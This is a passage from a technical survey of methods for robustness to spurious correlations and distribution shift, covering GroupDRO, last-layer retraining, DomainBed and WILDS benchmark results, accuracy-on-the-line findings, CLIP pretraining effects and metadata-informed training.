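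Discarding data has a drawback when the rare cases are less clearly defined, as in the chest X-ray experiments, where balancing often removed useful images.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether networks trained on pooled data fail to learn the stable features, or learn them but underuse them. They trained ResNet-50 networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary images and on images of birds on a plain grey background.

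| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Networks that failed on images with misleading backgrounds recognised the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. They had features for both the bird and the background, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. The classifier in the earlier example of cows and camels could likewise have avoided its errors by putting all its weight on shape.

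Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the last layer of the trained network, using a logistic regression fitted to a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as with GroupDRO. DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, from which it takes its balanced data. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

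Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch. They used paired images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complex image. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer recovered the complex feature well when the complex image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of examples, recovery was nearly complete for all three kinds of image. A network can therefore represent a feature that its predictions don't use.

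Retraining the last layer cannot add features that the network lacks or improve those it represents poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often an ImageNet network follows an object's shape when shape and texture conflict. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this rate from 21% to 34%, while training a whole network on them gave 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining (DFR) on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

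Later work reported that retraining on held-out data helps even without balancing the groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no such gain when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data. They concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better group balance, which can arise indirectly. For example, making blond and dark hair equally common in CelebA raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, without anyone recording gender.

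### Results from 2026

Scores on Waterbirds have changed little since these papers. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports the worst-group accuracies below. The paper's own method generates new backgrounds for each object, trains the network to give the different versions similar features, and then applies GroupDRO. MetaShift and NICO++ are other image benchmarks with changing contexts.

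| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds and GroupDRO | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The new method clearly leads only on MetaShift. GroupDRO was also sensitive to how training started. When Yadav and colleagues removed two initial passes that weighted all groups equally, performance on Waterbirds fell by about 4.8%.

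*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6% for GroupDRO on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, close to the 2019 figures. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% for GroupDRO and an average accuracy of 78.9%. Hill and colleagues note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so results on that dataset may have little room left to improve.

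### The limit on reweighting

Arjovsky and colleagues included an argument against this whole approach in the paper that introduced IRM. They consider the objective

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \big( R^e(f) - r_e \big),$$

where the constants $r_e$ allow for environments that are harder than others. GroupDRO with environments as groups is the case in which every $r_e$ is zero. Their Proposition 2 states that, under certain regularity conditions, there are weights $\lambda_e \ge 0$ for which the solution is a stationary point of the weighted average loss:

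$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f) = 0.$$

This holds because no small change to the model at the solution can lower all the largest losses at once, so their gradients must cancel when combined with suitable weights. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) prove the result for any finite number of environments with differentiable losses, without the other conditions.

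In the dust example, every linear rule except the one that copies the device's reading has a higher error when $s = 20$ than when $s = 10$. GroupDRO therefore puts all its weight on the environment with $s = 20$ and relies on the device slightly more than pooled training does, with a coefficient of 0.952 on its reading instead of 0.938. Changing the constants $r_e$ would not help, because no weighting of the two environments brings this coefficient close to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that robust learning would never find the invariant rule here.

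For convex losses, a stationary point is also a minimum, so ordinary training with the right fixed weights could reach the GroupDRO solution. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the GroupDRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to 1.0. Słowik and Bottou reply that the usual algorithms would not find such a solution either, so in practice GroupDRO differs little from training on a well-chosen mixture. The small gap between GroupDRO and simple balancing on three of the four datasets is consistent with their argument.

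Słowik and Bottou also warn about groups of unequal difficulty. Suppose a poor camera prevents any model from getting below a 30% error rate at one hospital, while 5% is achievable at another. A model with 30% errors at both hospitals has the same worst-group error as one with 30% and 5%, so minimising worst-group error does not favour the second model. They suggest setting each $r_e$ to the lowest loss that the same kind of model achieves when trained for that group alone.

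### Why both results hold

Proposition 2 does not conflict with the successes on Waterbirds, because the four groups there are so extreme that mixing them in some proportions makes the background useless as a cue or reverses its relation to the label. The test data contain the same four groups in different proportions, and GroupDRO covers this kind of change, as Kim and colleagues also point out.

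If the groups in Colored MNIST are the training environments, colour matches the label in 80% of images in one group and 90% in the other. Any mixture of these groups has a match rate between 80% and 90%, but the test environment's rate is 10%. If the same images are instead grouped by label and colour, reweighting the groups can produce any match rate, including 10%.

High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore evidence only that a classifier can handle new mixtures of the groups it was trained on. A classifier that has stopped using land and water as cues may also do well on birds photographed in a city, but neither the training objective nor the test covers such images. The same applies to images from a new scanner or from a camera in a new location, unless the training groups include the effects of that change.

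### Inferring the groups

Labelling the misleading attribute in every training image takes a lot of work, so several methods try to infer it. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, collects the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. It assumes that the first model relies on the misleading cue, so its mistakes identify the rare groups.

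Wrong labels can break this assumption. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of 1,000 images and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. A first model that relies on the background will disagree with the recorded label in about 140 images, of which 95 are mislabelled birds on their usual background and only 45 are the correctly labelled exceptions that JTT is meant to find. The assumption also fails if the misleading cue is harder to learn than the stable one, because the first model's mistakes are then just difficult images. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, JTT scored 75.6% on CelebA and ERM scored 79.7%, though JTT's results varied widely between runs.

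Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) applies a gentler version of the same idea to the last layer. As Hill and colleagues describe it, each held-out example gets a weight proportional to $\beta_y \exp(-\gamma \hat p)$, where $\beta_y$ corrects for the size of its class and $\hat p$ is the first model's probability for the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with a probability of 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one from the same class with a probability of 0.9.

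Another method, SSA, learns to predict the attribute from a small set of examples with group labels, then predicts it for the training set. The labelled examples must be representative enough for the predictions to carry over. SSA reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison.

Some recent methods need no group labels, even for validation. One of them, XRM, infers groups and passes them to GroupDRO (*ProME*, 2026). *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses XRM's groups as one component and reports 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA. It starts from a different pretrained network, a vision transformer, which may explain part of the difference from older scores. The gains are smaller without retraining. A method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) that adjusts a trained model's predictions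 raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA.

All these methods need some examples that contradict the misleading cue. If every waterbird in the data appears on water and every landbird on land, a model that relies on the background makes no mistakes that reveal it is doing so, and there is no rare group to infer or reweight. Someone then has to collect pictures of the missing combinations or supply outside knowledge about which cue to trust.

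## Benchmark comparisons with pooled training

GroupDRO's large gains on Waterbirds depend on labels for the misleading cue, but most developers know only which environment each example came from. Domain generalisation benchmarks test whether methods that use these environment labels outperform pooled training when tested on an environment held out of training. The differences have mostly been small, and researchers disagree about whether the methods or the benchmarks are the cause.

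### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty domain generalisation methods, but they had tested them on different datasets and with networks of different sizes. Some researchers did not explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a program that trains and tests all methods under the same conditions.

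The initial release covered seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST contain handwritten digits, which Rotated MNIST turns by a different angle in each environment. Terra Incognita has photographs from four camera-trap locations, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. PACS and Office-Home each show objects in four styles, and DomainNet shows them in six. In each run, the program holds out one environment for testing and trains on the others. *NICO++*, which introduced a later benchmark, describes this design as a compromise researchers accept because the usual datasets have so few environments.

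Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms: pooled ERM, IRM, GroupDRO with environments as groups, CORAL, DANN, C-DANN (a class-conditional version of DANN), MMD, Mixup and MLDG. Like CORAL and DANN, MMD matches feature distributions, but it uses a different measure of distance. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG simulates transfer between training environments. For each algorithm and test environment, they tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

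Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that pooled ERM beat the best published results on all four datasets where they compared the two. It scored 85.7% on PACS, for example, against 84.5% for the best earlier method, and 67.5% on Office-Home, against 65.5%. They credit a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as crops, mirror images and versions with changed colours. The other methods might gain from the same improvements, so only a comparison under equal conditions could show whether they improve on pooling.

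### Three rules for choosing a model

After training 20 networks, a developer has to choose one without labelled test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- **Training-environment validation** sets aside 20% of the data from each training environment, merges these examples and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new environment resembles the training environments.
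- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains a separate network for each training environment, with that environment left out, and measures accuracy there. It picks the hyperparameters with the best average and retrains on all the training environments. It assumes that all environments come from one distribution over environments.
- **Test-environment validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They limited it to one test per choice of hyperparameters and did not allow early stopping.

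The table gives each method's average accuracy in new environments over the seven datasets.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
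| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule, and GroupDRO, DANN and C-DANN did worse than ERM under all three. Changing the rule made a bigger difference than changing the method. ERM scored 5.1 points higher under the best rule than under the worst.

### How selection changes the Colored MNIST score

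Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, where ERM averaged 52.0% with training-environment validation, 34.2% with leave-one-environment-out validation and 58.5% with test-environment validation.

The score of 52.0% is close to the average expected from the best pooled rules. As shown earlier, when the test environment is the one where colour is usually wrong, the best pooled rule follows colour and scores 10%. When either of the other environments is held out, colour is right only 45% or 50% of the time in the remaining pool, so the best pooled rule follows shape and scores 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is about 53%.

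Leave-one-environment-out validation works badly here because there are only three environments. With one reserved for testing, each trial network trains on one of the other two and is scored on the remaining one. Suppose colour is right 80% of the time in one of these two environments and 10% in the other. A network that learns its training data well follows the colour relation in that data and scores 10% or 20% in the other environment, while a network that learns nothing scores about 50%. The method therefore favours hyperparameters that make a network learn badly, which probably explains the score of 34.2%. If accuracy was about 10% in the misleading environment, it averaged about 46% in the other two, which is no better than guessing.

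IRM's score rose from 51.8% with training-environment validation to 70.2% with test-environment validation, although both rules chose from the same sets of 20 networks. IRM had evidently produced some networks that mostly ignored colour. Training-environment validation favours networks that follow colour, because its data contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. On those data, a network that follows colour scores about 85%, while one that follows shape scores about 75%.

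IRM's small lead in the last column of the table depends entirely on this dataset. Over the other six, ERM averages about 1.8 points higher than IRM.

An average over test environments also hides the worst case. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods did well in the two Colored MNIST environments where colour is helpful and badly in the third. Adding a training environment where colour is right 70% of the time did not close the gap, but adding one where it is right 20% of the time brought the worst accuracy close to the median. Pooling is enough to explain this result. With the first addition, colour is right in 80% of the pooled data, still more often than shape. With the second, colour is right in only 63%, so the most accurate rule for the pooled data uses shape instead.

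### WILDS

DomainBed's environments are often artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label some cartoons, and they suggest classifying medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic task. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets from real applications, some with far more environments. The table shows five of these datasets.

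| Task | Environments | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | Hospitals | 5 | 455,954 |
| Identify animals in camera-trap photos (iWildCam) | Cameras | 323 | 203,029 |
| Predict the sentiment of product reviews (Amazon) | Reviewers | 2,586 | 539,502 |
| Complete computer code (Py150) | Code repositories | 8,421 | 150,000 |
| Predict the results of tests on molecules (OGB-MolPCBA) | Molecular scaffolds | 120,084 | 437,929 |

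Standard training gave substantially lower accuracy out of distribution than in distribution on every dataset, and the gap remained when Koh and colleagues used existing methods for handling distribution shift. Some of the datasets have thousands of environments, so a shortage of environments can't be the only reason these methods fail.

Some WILDS tasks test models on familiar environments in new proportions rather than on new environments. In one, a model that identifies land use from satellite images is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although the training data include both regions.

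Koh and colleagues included only datasets where a new environment lowered accuracy, so WILDS does not show how often such drops occur. They left out several other datasets, including restaurant and business reviews from new users and street scenes from new locations, because accuracy hardly changed.

A low score in a new environment also doesn't show whether a network lacks the stable features or gives them too little weight, as ERM networks did on Waterbirds. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) propose dividing the error into components with different causes. One of their measures is the accuracy of a second classifier at identifying the environment from the network's features within each class, minus the accuracy of guessing. With five environments, guessing is right 20% of the time, so a classifier that is right 60% of the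 time gives a value of 0.4. A value near zero means that the features of each class look much the same in every environment, so any remaining error must have another cause.

Nastl and Hardt found that using all the features worked better on tabular data, which is consistent with the image benchmark results. However, they compared sets of features rather than the training methods tested in DomainBed.

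### Accuracy on the line

One explanation for ERM's strength is that accuracy in new environments usually rises with accuracy in familiar ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on data from its training distribution and from a shifted one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

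The points usually fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy out of distribution}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy in distribution}) + b.$$

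Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. A model with 84% accuracy in distribution would have about 69% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% would have about 93%. Every model loses accuracy, but the models' ranking stays the same.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 when all points lie exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
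| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar images | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A reproduction of its test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or adding data from the same distribution moved models along the line but not away from it. If a new training method also stays on the line, it can do better in a new environment only by doing better in the familiar ones. Pooled training directly optimises accuracy in the familiar environments, so such a method would do worse in both familiar and new environments if it gave up some of that accuracy for invariance. Miller and colleagues leave open whether special training methods can rise above the line.

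They also found exceptions, including the tumour dataset Camelyon17, whose images come from hospitals with different staining and imaging procedures. Networks that were about 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the correlation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one.

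### Do the benchmarks test for spurious correlations?

Models that rely most on harmful shortcuts should do best in training environments and worst in new ones, but this pattern is rare in benchmark results. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it is rare because most benchmarks do not test for harmful shortcuts, rather than because such shortcuts are rare in practice.

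Colored MNIST can illustrate the argument. The table compares a network that follows colour with one that follows shape, in two possible test environments.

| Network | Training environments | Test, colour right 80% of the time | Test, colour right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 85% | 80% | 10% |
| Follows shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Colour is an unstable cue in both cases, but relying on it lowers a network's accuracy only in the last column. The test detects this problem only if colour predicts the label correctly less than 75% of the time. Above 75%, relying on colour raises the benchmark score, and accuracy rises together in the training and test environments.

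Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They examine datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and find that most show accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. In the paper's latest abstract, they recommend looking for natural interventions that strongly change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

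Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case that such a benchmark should include. Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, and it learned to look for a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Detection matters most for new patients who don't have a tube yet. If the test hospital's images also show mostly treated patients, relying on the tube will raise the model's score.

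The argument limits what DomainBed can show about invariance methods. The benchmark results still support pooling for a developer who expects new environments to differ from the old ones in the same mild way that the benchmark's environments differ from each other.

A benchmark is also hard to judge by its scatter plot, because the pattern depends on the models as well as the data. Suppose every model in a study relies on the background to the same extent and they differ only in how well they recognise shapes. Their accuracies in the training and test environments would rise together even if the background were badly misleading in the test environment.

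### Cases where the relation reverses

Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that the choice of models can hide an inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. For Camelyon17, they took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each. They did this with ten new seeds per network and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ERM models.

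They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with an extra penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. If $g_i(h)$ is the highest output of classifier $i$ for the features $h$, the penalty adds up

$$\nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h)$$

over all pairs of classifiers and all training images. Each gradient shows which changes in the features would raise the output most, so a low penalty means that the classifiers rely on different features. This produced models with a much wider range of accuracies than ERM alone.

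Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the training hospitals and then fell. The ERM models lay mostly on the falling part, so further training improved their results at the training hospitals and worsened them at the new one. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ERM models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks in one graph, the reversal disappeared. The models instead formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy at the training hospitals and very different accuracy at the new one.

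They tested five more datasets and found reversals in four. One was Waterbirds, where the design makes a reversal likely. In another, models trained on abstracts of scientific papers from one period had to sort abstracts from a different period into 172 subject categories. When a reversal occurs, choosing a model by its accuracy in the training environments, as DomainBed's training-environment validation does, will miss the best one for the new environment.

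In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that wrong labels and irrelevant features can together be enough to produce a reversal. They prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under distribution shift when both are present. Qiao and Low reached a similar conclusion about label noise and shortcuts in their analysis of memorisation.

### Reversals inside an average

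A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many images on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to select a fixed number of examples, minimising the correlation across models between accuracy on those examples and accuracy in the training environments.

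The table shows the largest sets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | All test examples | Largest set with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
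| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. Choosing a model by its average accuracy would therefore tend to give worse results for most of these patients.

A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so the team measured the correlations on models not used in the search. The correlations were still negative, though weaker when the search and test models came from different families of networks. The correlation was positive on random sets of images and near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. Among the X-rays, 39% of the selected images and 38% of all images showed healthy patients, so a different mix of labels does not explain the result.

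This is good evidence that better models fail systematically on certain images, but weaker evidence that spurious correlations are the reason. Mislabelled images would have the same effect, because a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. Mislabelling could not plausibly account for 77% of the X-rays, but it might matter for the smaller sets in PACS and VLCS. The team also tried generating descriptions of the selected images automatically, such as frost or motion blur for the camera traps, but found them unreliable, partly because people cannot see many of the features that networks use.

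### The effect of pretraining

DomainBed's networks for photographs were pretrained on ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that this gives them information about the test environment. The effect was strongest when the test environment resembled ImageNet and absent when it was very different. Training from scratch would avoid the problem, but datasets such as PACS and VLCS are too small for that, and few developers would give up pretraining.

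Newer methods start from much larger pretrained models such as CLIP, whose training images may include the styles held out for testing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found this for renditions. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the newer methods' success comes from this pretraining.

The study used a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images. Before further training, it measured the similarity between CLIP's representations of each test image and of a caption with the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". This alignment score predicted accuracy after further training much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image. Accuracy was close to zero for some low scores and nearly perfect for high ones.

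Teterwak and colleagues then divided five DomainBed datasets at a score of 0.21. They discarded images with scores below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the label often appeared as text in the picture. Discarding the low-scoring images removed 12.4% of VLCS, the largest share of any dataset. The table gives average accuracies in the held-out environments. The last row shows a reference model that was also trained on data from the test environment.

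| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Pooled ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Parameter averaging (MPA) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO and MPA combined | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Training includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

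Pooled ERM clearly lost this comparison. It did worse even than CLIP without further training, which suggests that fine-tuning overwrote useful features. Teterwak and colleagues used recommended hyperparameters rather than searching for new ones, so gentler training might have narrowed the gap.

The methods that beat ERM mostly work by preserving what the network has already learned. CLIPood keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained model, MIRO keeps the features close, and MPA averages the weights from many steps of training. None of them relies on comparing the training environments. CORAL does, and it scored slightly below ERM. The results show that developers can improve on plain pooling, but they do not support matching features across environments.

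Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. CLIPood's accuracy was 27.6 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. The reference model also scored 15.2 points lower on the poorly aligned images, even though it had trained on the test environment, so more than half of CLIPood's drop may reflect images that are hard for any model, such as those where the object is small.

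Pretraining fell short most clearly on camera-trap images. On Terra Incognita, CLIPood scored 58.5% and the reference model 92.4%, so a network trained on images from the location can recognise most of these animals. On PACS, the two scored 96.8% and 97.2%, so a better method could show almost no advantage there.

### Where invariance methods do win

Defenders of invariance methods can point out that most DomainBed datasets do not contain the problem these methods address. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about their own benchmark. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes which images occur but probably gives little information about the correct label for a given image. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected pooled training to do well on such tasks.

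The methods made their largest gains on Colored MNIST, provided that the developer could use test data to choose among networks. In that case, IRM, MMD (63.4%), C-DANN (62.0%) and GroupDRO (61.2%) each beat pooled ERM by more than two points. When the developer chose networks using validation data from the training environments, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%.

Gains on photographs were smaller and less consistent. On VLCS, DANN scored 80.1% and C-DANN 80.2% with test-environment validation, compared with 77.8% for ERM. With training-environment validation, DANN's lead over ERM shrank to 1.3 points. On Office-Home, both methods did worse than ERM under all three validation rules.

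Methods that use group labels, such as GroupDRO and last-layer retraining, achieved larger gains on photographs in Waterbirds and CelebA. Zhou and colleagues suggest that in these datasets and Colored MNIST, the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between environments or groups, so comparing the environments or groups can reveal it. In DomainBed's other datasets, the differences tend to be subtle and spread over many features, which makes the unstable features harder to separate from the rest. This is their interpretation of earlier results, and they did not test it on the DomainBed photographs.

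## When the right answer depends on the environment

Zhu and colleagues argue that pooled training is hard to beat on image benchmarks because one classifier can do well in every environment. But under posterior drift, the best label for the same input can differ between environments. A predictor that receives only the input must then be wrong in some of them, and it can only do better if it also receives information about the environment.

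### Three optimal risks

Zhu and colleagues use the term metadata, written $M$, for partial information about an environment that a model has at test time. It could be an annotator's age or a sample of unlabelled inputs. They assume that metadata would add nothing for someone who already knew the environment. They then compare the lowest possible error rates of three kinds of predictor, averaged over new environments from the same population as the training environments:

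$$R^*_{\text{pool}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{info}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{full}}.$$

The first predictor receives only the input, the second receives the input and the metadata, and the third receives the input and the environment itself. The order follows because a predictor can always ignore extra information.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of annotators. In the first group, 70% call a certain sentence offensive, and in the second, 30% do. An annotator's profile points to the right group 80% of the time. If it points to the first group, the chance that the annotator calls the sentence offensive is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$.

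| Information besides the sentence | Chance of "offensive" | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Profile | 62% or 38% | 38% |
| Actual group | 70% or 30% | 30% |

### A lower bound on the gain

The gain from metadata depends on two quantities. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, given the input and the metadata. The disagreement rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that two independent draws of the metadata for the same input lead to different best labels. If the margin is at least $\gamma$ for every input and every value of the metadata, Zhu and colleagues prove that

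$$R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{info}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

In the example, the margin is $0.62 - 0.38 = 0.24$ and the disagreement rate is 0.5, so the bound guarantees a gain of at least 6 percentage points, while the actual gain is 12.

The factor of one half comes from comparing two probabilities. For a given input, let $\pi$ be the probability that the pooled classifier's answer is also the best one given the metadata. The pooled answer is then suboptimal with probability $1 - \pi$. Two independent draws of the metadata lead to different best labels with probability at most $1 - \pi^2 = (1+\pi)(1-\pi)$, which is at most $2(1-\pi)$. The pooled answer is therefore suboptimal at least half as often as two draws lead to different best labels, and each suboptimal answer raises the probability of an error by at least $\gamma$.

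The bound is nearly exact when one group is rare. If 90% of annotators belong to the first group and the model is given each annotator's group, the gain is 4 points and the bound is 3.6. But a single input with two equally likely labels makes $\gamma$ zero, so the bound no longer guarantees any gain. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in a more general theorem, which weights each disagreement between the pooled and informed classifiers by its own margin. With only two labels, this weighted average equals the gain.

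### When one classifier is best everywhere

A universal Bayes classifier is a single function of the input that gives the best label in every environment. If one exists, metadata cannot lower the optimal error rate, and pooled training reaches that rate given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

The label probabilities may still differ between environments, as in the earlier example where 70% of one group and 90% of another call a sentence offensive. Knowing the group would improve the estimated probability but not the accuracy of the predicted label.

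Metadata can also help when the model is too simple. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, inputs lie between 0 and 2 in one environment, where the label is positive above 1. In the other environment, inputs lie between 4 and 6, and the label is positive above 5. A classifier with one threshold cannot be right in both, and its lowest possible error rate is 20% if 60% of the data come from the first environment. A linear classifier that also receives the environment can use a different threshold in each and make no errors. A more flexible classifier could do the same without metadata, because the input already shows which environment it came from.

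Even if a universal classifier exists, training may not find it, as the cow example shows. The theorem compares the best possible predictors for one population of environments, so it does not cover shortcuts learned during training or environments outside that population.

### Why invariance does not help here

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO use environment labels during training, but their final predictor receives only the input. Its average error rate therefore cannot be lower than $R^*_{\text{pool}}$. In the annotator example, these methods have an average error rate of at least 50%, whatever penalty they use.

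Requiring invariance can remove useful information. The expected label of the disputed sentence differs between the two groups, so a representation that lets the classifier recognise the sentence violates IRM's constraint. Exact IRM could keep only features that both groups interpret the same way.

This argument concerns average error, whereas IRM targets worst-case error. Information about the environment can help there too. On Colored MNIST, a model told that the colours were reversed in the test environment could score 90% by predicting the opposite of the label that colour indicated in training, compared with 75% by using shape alone.

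### Training with metadata

Environment-informed ERM, which Zhu and colleagues call domain-informed ERM, adds the metadata $m_e$ of each training environment to the input:

$$\hat f_{\text{info}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e, m_e),\, y_i^e\big).$$

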